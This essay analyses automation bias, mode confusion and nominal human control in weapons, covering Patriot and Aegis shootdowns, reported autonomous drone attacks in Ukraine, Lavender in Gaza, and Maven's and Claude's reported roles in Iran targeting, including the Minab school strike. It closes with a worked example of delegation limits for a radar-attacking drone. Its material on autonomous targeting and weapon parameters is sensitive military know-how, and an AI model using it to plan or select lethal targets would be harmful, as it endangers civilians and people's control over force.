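On 2 April the Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, adds that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could create such "ghost tracks". It treats this as the least predictable part of the Patriot accidents. The tactical director, running the engagement from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According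 to Hawley, he only meant to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. US Central Command's summary, as The Washington Post (2004) reported it, instead emphasised that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Both accounts can be true. But if everyone believed a missile was coming, they might well have fired a few seconds later in semi-automatic mode too, and the confusion about modes may have mattered only because it left less time for somebody to notice the error.

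An Army board thought the director had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls that judgment hindsight. He is not a neutral witness, since he had predicted this kind of accident eleven years earlier, but he also led the Army's later study of what had gone wrong with the crews. Outsiders had little other information for some time. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that the Army's investigation was still secret ten months after White's death.

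### Mode confusion and automation bias

The director's mistake, as Hawley describes it, is a clear case of mode confusion, which the human factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied among airline pilots in the 1990s. An operator who has lost track of the mode may take an action that has a different effect from the one intended. Readying a Patriot launcher is a preparatory step in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode, with a target already on the screen, it is the last human decision before the missile launches.

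The mistake made by the crew that shot down the Tornado looks more like automation bias, because they relied on the software's classification more than it deserved. The director, by contrast, misunderstood who would make the decision to fire. Telling crews to be more sceptical of the software might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have corrected the director's misunderstanding of the mode. Commanders had already added a precaution because they no longer trusted the software, and that precaution caused his routine order to result in a launch.

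The Army later replaced the standby workaround with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Hawley describes the setting as a step back from full automation in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

Patriot's record against missiles makes it easy to see why crews trusted it. The Defense Science Board found that it engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. Patriot shot down an aircraft on only two of them, about one in 20,000, but because real targets were so rare, those two made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units.

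Crews who judged the system by its record against missiles would have had almost no reason to doubt it. They needed to know how often its alarms would be false when nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The Defense Science Board concluded that training operators to trust the software suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but that the attacks in this war were not heavy.

### The Vincennes

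The best-documented case of a crew's beliefs differing from its system's data is an older accident, in which the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The Vincennes carried Aegis, which combines radar, computers and missiles and can track many targets at once. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

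The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed those minutes from tapes of the ship's radar data and many of the operators' button presses. The tapes contradicted much of what the crew had reported:

| | What the ship's computers recorded | What the crew reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending; two operators recalled 7,800 feet |
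| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 to 450 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | Also Mode II, a military signal |
| Type of aircraft | No identification by the sensors | Iranian F-14 fighter |

The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 began with a real signal. An operator checking the aircraft's IFF picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because his equipment kept receiving signals from the range of the airfield unless he changed the setting by hand. He reported an F-14, and another operator labelled the aircraft as one on the large screen. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the airline timetable and found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones and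 the flight was late. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, who was busy with the gunboats, raised a hand to show that he had heard.

Operators then began to report that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although their own consoles would have shown it climbing. The captain's large screen could not show altitude, so he relied on his senior air defence adviser, who relied on the reports. The adviser could have checked the console in front of him, but he trusted people over data, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had found reliable.

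The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft was no threat to his ship, and people in the control room were talking excitedly about a commercial flight. The information was good enough for some sailors to identify the aircraft correctly, though the Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for it.

Nobody has fully explained the reports of a descent. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit the evidence to the event they expect. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, explores a possible mix-up of track numbers. Aegis first labelled the airliner track 4474, then changed the number to 4131 to match the one the Sides was using. Soon afterwards a British ship used 4474 for a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles away, so anyone who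 looked up the old number would have read that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

The official timeline lends this some support, as it shows one operator on the Vincennes calling up track 4474 for five seconds, when that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later recalled speeds very close to this for the airliner, which was flying about 65 knots slower. The match could be a coincidence, and the tapes did not record what the captain and his closest advisers called up on their consoles. *Machine Failing* mentions a third possibility, that operators misread the falling distance to the aircraft as a falling altitude.

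Senior officers disagreed about whether the mistake mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome, because the captain would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft coming at him from a military airfield as hostile anyway. The captain had less than a minute to decide once the aircraft came within ten miles. If Crowe was right, the crew might still have shot down the airliner even if it had read its consoles perfectly. But Crowe also recommended that the Navy look at ways to show on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which suggests he thought the information could matter in future incidents.

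### What Aegis had identified

Later accounts have overstated what the computer did in the Vincennes case. Kahn and colleagues, who cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. The official report does not support this. In it, Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this still required human judgment.

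Aegis had recorded a climb and a Mode III code, both consistent with an airliner, although the code alone was weak evidence because Iranian military aircraft could also send Mode III codes. The crew labelled the track, first as "unknown, assumed enemy", in line with standing instructions, and then as an F-14. The ship's computers could automatically label aircraft as enemies, but only those above 55,000 feet flying faster than 1,150 knots. The crew overlooked accurate readings but did not overrule an identification made by the system.

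The captain of USS Vincennes, not the ship's software, decided to fire on Iran Air Flight 655, and he turned a key to authorise the launch. The ship's one working Phalanx gun was in automatic mode but with a hold on firing. The officer coordinating the air defence kept pressing "engage" while his console prompted him to select a weapon, and he found the right button three seconds after the captain had turned the key. A rule requiring human approval for every attack would not have prevented the shootdown, because the captain approved it.

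The tapes are also a reason for caution about every other inquiry into what a crew believed. Several operators, who may well have been sincere, told investigators about altitudes thousands of feet lower than those the ship's computers had recorded for the same moments. The published summaries of the Patriot accidents contain no comparable second-by-second record, so it is harder to check what those crews saw and thought.

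### Different services, different habits

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the two weapons in a case study of how an organisation's policies and procedures can create bias. The comparison is useful because both systems can automate much of an engagement, yet the Army and the Navy gave their crews quite different habits.

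The Army taught Patriot crews to trust the machine. According to Hawley, after the 1991 war it reduced their training and experience levels and moved people to new jobs before they became proficient. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised training by rote drills and a "blind faith in technology". Crews who have practised only the standard sequence are poorly prepared when the software shows them something unusual.

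The rules on the Vincennes kept people in charge by allowing only the captain and one other officer to release weapons, while Aegis supplied them with information. The weak point was how that information passed between people. Unlike the Patriot crews, who relied too much on software, the officers of the Vincennes relied too much on one another. The captain had moved his best air defence officer to a seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer to coordinate the air picture. Crist thought this removed a check on what the captain was told.

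*Machine Failing* traces both sets of accidents back to the way the Pentagon bought software. Contractors worked from fixed requirements, and crews tried the software only when it was too late to change much. Matt Jaffe, who had served on ships in the Vietnam War, was an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis. He wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but he lost the argument. He recalled that the Navy's review of the software requirements consisted of one meeting that lasted a few hours.

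Crews misunderstood the software, but engineers could also misjudge how crews would use it. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because the battery's computer lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they did not treat it as urgent because they assumed no crew would run the computer for so long.

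This explanation fits the Vincennes's displays and the Scud well, but the Tornado less so, since better software design would not have supplied the battery's missing radio equipment. Still, it addresses something the official inquiries overlook. Military officers usually staff these inquiries and, according to *Machine Failing*, tend to avoid examining the decisions of senior people who buy the weapons. The Vincennes report refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never to RCA.

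These systems date from the Cold War, but the Navy had a similar accident in December 2024. The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American F/A-18 for a Houthi cruise missile and shot it down over the Red Sea, and narrowly missed another. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know that their ship's IFF was not working. The Tornado crew had faced a similar problem, but the fault was in the aircraft rather than the launcher's equipment.

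The Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with its carrier group. Its crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Navy investigators found that the IFF software problem affected other ships too, but still held the captain responsible and called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent".

Patriot, an older system, classified the Tornado by written criteria, so the British board could read them and judge them too broad. A newer drone that recognises tanks in camera images may have no such criteria for a commander or an investigator to read.

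### How much the operator decides

Bode and Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that decades of automation in air defence have reduced operators to a nominal role. Besides Flight 655 and the Patriot accidents, they examine the shooting down of a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014 and of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. If they are right, human control can become meaningless as militaries automate one function after another, without anyone deciding to give it up.

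The Patriot accidents are stronger evidence than the Vincennes shootdown that human control can be nominal. US law has long required "positive human control" over some missile defences, and in Hawley's experience officials considered this satisfied by little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". He adds that an automatic weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. On the Vincennes, by contrast, people made all the important decisions and made them badly. More automation might have helped if it had shown the captain that the aircraft was climbing.

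Defenders of these weapons can reply that they have protected ships and bases for decades, always with human authorisation. Horowitz's account of the Phalanx, in which a commander authorises the gun and an operator chooses its mode, is an argument of this kind. Patriot's record against ballistic missiles in 2003 is good evidence that the arrangement can work. But a successful interception does not show that the operator contributed anything, because a weapon that picks the right target by itself will have the same record whether or not its operator is alert.

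Records of operators stopping a mistaken attack would be better evidence, but militaries seldom publish them. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses involving Patriot in 1991. Crews may have made good decisions in some of these cases, but nobody seems to have studied them as carefully as the shootdowns. He also reports that later tests of Patriot software still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events didn't follow the script.

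After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A similar restriction was still in place in 2017. This made human approval more than a formality, but crews often have too little time to request it when a ballistic missile is approaching. Hawley thinks the coalition was lucky that Iraq had no more ballistic missiles to fire.

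## Reports from the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

The officers who investigated the Vincennes shootdown had tapes of the ship's radar data and could question the crew. Journalists covering current wars have much less evidence. It usually comes from a manufacturer who wants to talk or officials who won't give their names, and occasionally from wreckage. But the technology they describe is much newer. They have reported on drones in Ukraine that apparently chose their own targets, and on decision-support systems in Gaza and Iran that only recommend targets. If a person approves whatever such a system recommends, though, the software is effectively choosing the targets.

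### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist reported on a Ukrainian test from about two years earlier, in which autonomous drones had been set to destroy anything in a given area. The magazine's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the drone maker Aero Center. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes the source as a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. The later accounts of the test also depend on him.

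According to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), Kokhanovskyy said that ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a chosen area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode". They then had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The drones reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. If his description is right, these were autonomous weapons under the US definition, because people chose only the area and the time.

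Without video, nobody could have watched the attacks. Particle News, an automated news digest, reports that the death toll comes from later reconnaissance, which found "a couple" of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Such reconnaissance can't easily show which drone attacked what, or rule out that another weapon killed the men. The result is also modest compared with Kokhanovskyy's claim, quoted in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), that "we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. Some of the ten drones may have found nothing, missed, or failed to recognise soldiers who were present. A commander planning to use such a drone would need to know what its software can recognise, and whether it would attack a wounded or surrendering soldier.

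Kokhanovskyy stands to benefit from the story. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine's rules bar fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and he wants the government to change them. He is also building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that would need a human only for the last step. But he was describing something his government officially does not do, which a manufacturer might have preferred to keep quiet. The government has not confirmed the test. Something like it probably took place, but Kokhanovskyy is the only source for the details.

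### Following a target and choosing one

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that Ukraine officially prohibits "the use of AI during the final stage of target interception". This policy is easy to misread, because taken literally it would ban a technique already common at the front. The Russian exile news site Meduza (2026) notes that machine vision has been used on a large scale only in the final stage of an attack, when it locks onto a target that an operator has already chosen.

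In terminal guidance, a pilot flies a drone by video, spots a vehicle and marks it. Even if jamming cuts the link as the drone gets close, software follows the marked vehicle from one camera image to the next and steers the drone into it. The weapon is semi-autonomous under the US definitions because a person selected the target, as with a homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft.

When software selects the target, it starts from a description, such as "tank" or "person", and looks for something that fits. The difference matters most when the situation changes after the last human decision:

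| | Terminal guidance | Target selection by software |
|---|---|---|
| What a person chooses | One particular object | An area and a type of target |
| When a person last sees the target | Usually moments before impact | Before launch, if at all |
| If the target drives away | The drone follows it, or loses it and misses | The drone may attack something else that fits |
| Typical error | Losing the target, or jumping to an object beside it | Mistaking a civilian object for a military one |
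| What the commander must predict | Whether the software will hold its lock | What else in the area could resemble a target |

An observer on the ground might be unable to tell these two functions apart. In both cases a drone with no working radio link flies the last stretch by itself and hits a vehicle, and both functions can run on the same camera and small computer. News reports often don't distinguish them either, though a drone can complete the last seconds of an attack without having searched for the target itself. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), for example, describes drones that can "fly, hunt, and strike with little human control", sometimes completing those last seconds on their own.

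Ukrainian statements about the two uses also differ. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. Yet Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces in Crimea are testing AI systems that select targets independently. It adds that nobody has reported any deaths from those attacks. Both statements can be true if attacks carried out as tests do not count as fielding.

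Kokhanovskyy is a manufacturer and Fedorov is a politician. The reporting largely omits field commanders, who would have to choose between terminal guidance and target selection. It is therefore unclear whether they treat the two as separate decisions or think of both simply as switching on the AI.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone that killed them. It relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who examined wreckage. According to Meduza's summary of the report, they gave several reasons for believing that the drones were fully autonomous. Some of these reasons are stronger than others.

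The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody was steering them by radio. Some drones receive commands through a fibre-optic cable instead, but investigators would presumably have noticed a cable. The drones contained Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, Ukrainian officials said, and it held images of the terrain that would have helped the drone stay on course.

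None of this shows that the software chose a target, because a drone that simply flew to a programmed point could also have no antenna and carry the same terrain images. The evidence for target selection is the drone's code. Ukrainian experts said it showed what kinds of targets the developers had trained the drone to recognise, but Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Times reporters saw the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones and photographed the minicomputers inside. Meduza points out that their article does not show what was left of the drone that killed the three people.

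If the Ukrainian experts are right, Russian operators chose the gas station and the software was meant to pick out an object there, such as a propane tank. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching any such object. So neither the operators nor the software seems to have selected the three people who died. The immediate cause was a navigation failure, which could also happen to a drone using terminal guidance.

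Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but they had also selected a place. This complicates the label "fully autonomous", which Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) and others used. Under the US definitions, the propane tanks at one particular gas station might count as a specific target group. The drone was arguably semi-autonomous if the operators selected those tanks as a group, but autonomous if it would have attacked any propane tank it came across. Either way, people decided more in Zaporizhzhia than they reportedly did near Bakhmut, where the drones could attack whatever they found.

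### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's military used two decision-support systems in Gaza to recommend targets. Gospel mostly recommended buildings, while Lavender identified people suspected of belonging to armed groups.

Much of the controversy began with an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew about one in ten of these identifications was wrong. One officer said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. If the first two figures are right, some 3,700 people were marked by mistake, and checking that the target was male would have caught few of the errors.

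The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". Citing Elizabeth Dwoskin's reporting from late 2024, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. This shifts attention from the officer using the software to whoever set the confidence level it had to reach.

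Suppose software scores everyone in its records on how likely they are to be a militant, and lists those who score above a confidence threshold. If commanders lower the threshold, the list gets longer and the added names have weaker evidence behind them. One of the officers in the original investigation said that the number of people marked kept changing because it depended on where the threshold was set. Commanders who set a threshold therefore decide how many mistakes to accept, even if they never look at an individual name. In an autonomous weapon, a number like this would be part of the delegation limit.

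The two explanations can both be true. A low threshold gives officers more names to check and makes hasty approvals more harmful. Kahn and colleagues make their correction in a footnote to a study on another subject, and say that the controversies are beyond the study's scope. The correction is a reason to doubt that 20 seconds was typical, but it doesn't show how long reviews usually took. The military's denial doesn't show this either, because analysts could have followed a rule to verify each target and still done so quickly.

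### What Maven did in Iran

The American air campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. Before such a campaign, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools. Weapons specialists match targets to munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners and operations staff turn the result into orders for individual units. Defense One (2026) describes these steps and reports that the Maven Smart System compresses at least some of them.

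The American software company Palantir built Maven, which combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports in one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Maven can suggest targets, help rank them, and help calculate the fuel and munitions needed, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Albergotti reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, has the smaller role of scanning and summarising documents. Air Force Times describes a larger role, in which Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. A commander could reasonably accept a document summary after a quick look, but would need to read a legal justification much more closely.

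The US used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, ten times what had been possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Vision of Humanity reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had counted more than 13,000 by 9 April. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, though officers could have had longer to consider each one because teams work in parallel and many targets had probably been on lists for years. The number of people involved may matter more. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which an Army unit with Maven and 20 people performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. Only some of the 2,000 would have examined targets, but a smaller staff still has fewer chances to notice that a building has changed.

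Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. He also said AI could cut processes that had taken hours or days to seconds. The two claims are compatible, but what those humans do before they decide matters more as the process gets faster.

Other descriptions of Maven's role are harder to reconcile. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that AI played a major role in "selecting targets", but Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not independently select or remove targets, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). In a speech the year before the war, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, discussed 1,000 recommendations an hour and "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield",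 according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. It isn't clear whether he meant that the software would choose targets or that people would choose them faster with its help.

All of them could be describing the same process, in which software proposes a target and a person accepts it. Whether the person's approval is more than a formality depends on how often people say no. Experts in Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* say human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp. Cooper's statement implies the opposite. Data on how many recommendations staff rejected, and why, would be better evidence than either.

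### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States carried out the strike and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, though other counts are higher.

Critics quickly blamed AI. According to Albergotti, reports that the US had used Claude in capturing the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had primed them to do so. But on 11 March The New York Times reported a preliminary finding that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Investigators were still examining whether AI or other software was to blame. According to Futurism, officials told the newspaper that it was human error regardless of what the investigators found,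 which seems premature given that the inquiry was unfinished. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report, also described a probable intelligence error on the target list.

A week later Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. The school was inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note was lost between systems that did not share information.

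People first blamed the strike on the school in Minab on AI, and later on old data and human mistakes. The explanation changed again in September, when people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. They said some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. These details come from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting and its unnamed sources.

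Bloomberg's account suggests that the headline on Albergotti's article is too simple. Albergotti wrote that AI would be unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people can. That may be true of software instructed to check whether a building is still a military site, but Maven apparently used the old label without checking it and passed the error on. The outdated record, the recommendation and the staff who trusted it all seem to have contributed, and a better check at any of these points might have prevented the strike.

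After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian, though it still cannot correct outdated entries in the military's main intelligence databases. The changes suggest that Maven lacked these functions before, so an officer who took a recommendation to mean that the software had checked the site against recent information would probably have been mistaken about what the system does, much as the Patriot director was apparently mistaken about his batteries' mode. But "too much confidence" could also describe officers who knew that Maven hadn't checked and had no time to do so themselves.

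David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that person's approval was no safeguard if they were looking at the same wrong label. Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They would have had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones.

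### Who has been able to check

Outsiders have inspected very little of this. The Pentagon had not released its Minab investigation by late October, and EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to hold it until after the midterm elections. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, from the monitoring group Airwars, describes how the Associated Press used the group's casualty records to help reconstruct the strike. Such work can establish who died and probably whose missile it was, but not what was on an officer's screen. When Airwars and The Independent asked Central Command whether AI had caused an error in an earlier strike, in February 2024, a spokesperson referred them to an internal investigation.

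The people who have access also have reasons to favour particular explanations. Those who run Maven would rather blame the database, while those who maintain the database would rather blame the software or the officers who relied on it. Their accounts may still be accurate. Several news organisations reached the outdated-data explanation through their own sources, which gives it some support that the Bakhmut story lacks.

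The reports are harder to compare because they use the same words for different things. Newser calls drones that hunt for targets "semi-autonomous". Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, uses the word for the kind of warfare that led to the Minab strike, in which software had helped staff choose a fixed site for a missile attack. Air Force Times uses it for a language model that ranks a list. None of these uses matches the US definition, which concerns what a weapon does after someone activates it. "Autonomous" can be just as broad. In Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), published just before UN talks on these weapons, a French researcher points out that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it.

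Errors can then end up in reference works. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) calls the Bakhmut deaths the "first confirmed instance" of their kind, based on one manufacturer's claim. According to *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), the drone in Zaporizhzhia selected and struck the gas station, although the operators had reportedly chosen it and the drone missed. *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) attributes the Minab strike to an AI system, "reportedly Claude", although the first reports of outdated data had appeared a week earlier. All three summaries give the software a larger or more certain role than the evidence supports. A researcher counting incidents in the database would conclude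 that autonomous killing is better documented than it is.

Better records could settle some of these disputes. A system like Maven could log each recommendation, who approved it, how long they took and what they looked at before approving it. An inquiry with access could then compare the log with what officers remembered. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone without a data link may leave no video or operator log. If the drone explodes on impact, it may also destroy any record it carried. Ukrainian experts could examine the code from Zaporizhzhia only because the minicomputer survived and the code was not encrypted.

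## Writing down what may be delegated

The ten drones near Bakhmut reportedly had only two limits, an area and a time chosen by people, within which the software could attack anything it recognised. A phrase such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" gives no measurable standard for deciding whether those limits were enough. A specific limit, such as no attacks after 4 a.m., can be checked against the time of each attack.

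To turn a general standard into conditions like that, a commander's staff must decide the value of each condition, who or what checks it, and what the weapon does when the condition isn't met or nobody can tell whether it is met. If they forget that last case, a programmer will probably decide it for them.

### Eight things to settle

Most proposals list similar variables. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes the restrictions that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed in 2017 on a weapon's tasks, types of target, surroundings, time frame and movement. A later draft by the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, also covered the number of attacks, changes to the mission and the ability to deactivate the weapon. A commander would want to add expected civilian presence, lost communications and the software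 version.

The choice of target type matters most to the ICRC. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to use autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets through their use, purpose or location, and can quickly lose that status. A warship remains a military objective, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians when the drone arrives. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would rule out the Bakhmut drones however small the area they operated in.

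Area and duration belong together because both determine how out of date the commander's knowledge is when the weapon attacks. A lorry at 60 kilometres an hour can enter the area from 30 kilometres away in half an hour. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC's delegate pointed out that the draft set no maximum for either. The people planning each attack would have to choose the limits.

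By the time of that debate, the draft no longer included the number of attacks, and the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted it back. The number matters separately from area and duration, because a dozen drones searching the same valley for the same hour could make one attack or twelve.

Few weapons can count the civilians around a target, so people usually check expected civilian presence before launch, and that check needs an expiry time. The staff must also choose whether a weapon that loses communications continues, circles, returns or destroys itself.

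Whether a person can abort an attack depends on how much time there is. Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people should be able to "give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system", citing air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. The objection is good for a gun like the Phalanx but weaker for a drone that circles for an hour before it attacks.

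Software version is the easiest variable to overlook. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers at a UN consultation in January wanted any modification of an AI system to trigger new training and technical support. Some also worried about draft wording under which nothing could "significantly" modify the mission parameters without human intervention. Under that wording, somebody would have to decide what counts as significant. A delegation limit can avoid this problem by approving only one named software version.

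### A limit for a drone that attacks radars

Suppose a brigade wants to clear a route for rescue helicopters. It has a drone that, like the Harpy, circles over an area and dives onto any radar whose signal matches its stored library. The drone carries one warhead, a camera and a radio link to an operator. The drone and all the numbers here are invented. An officer writes this limit:

> The drone may attack enemy air defence radars in Area K for two hours, provided no civilians are nearby. If it loses communications, it will continue its mission or return to base. The operator may abort at any time.

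It reads well and works in an easy case. If an enemy radar is transmitting from a bare hilltop 40 minutes after launch and the link is working, everyone would agree that the drone may attack.

The radar would still be a military objective by nature if it stood beside a hospital, so the ICRC's rule on target types wouldn't protect the hospital. The officer's draft relies on "nearby", which software cannot apply without a distance. "Civilians" is also the wrong word, because a military hospital may hold only wounded soldiers, whom the law of war protects too.

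The staff can work out a distance by adding the possible errors to the range of the fragments. If fragments are dangerous out to 150 metres, the drone can misjudge the radar's position by 50 metres, and the map can misplace the hospital's fence by 100 metres, the drone needs a gap of 300 metres. It would then not attack a radar 250 metres from the fence. A commander might still lawfully attack that radar in some other way, after weighing the expected harm against the military advantage. The drone can't make that judgment, so its limit should be stricter than the law.

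Next, jamming cuts the link for 12 minutes. "Continue its mission or return to base" allows two opposite responses, and the commander may not know which one the engineers chose. The draft also doesn't define how long the link must be silent before communications count as lost. Even 30 seconds may be too long. If a dive takes 20 seconds, the drone could lose its link at the top of the dive and hit the ground before it registered the loss.

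Radar crews can protect themselves by switching off their radar. If a crew does this 12 seconds before the drone hits, the target is still an enemy radar, but the drone can no longer confirm its location. Breaking off the attack seems the better rule here because, although the crew survives, the radar isn't tracking the helicopters while it is off.

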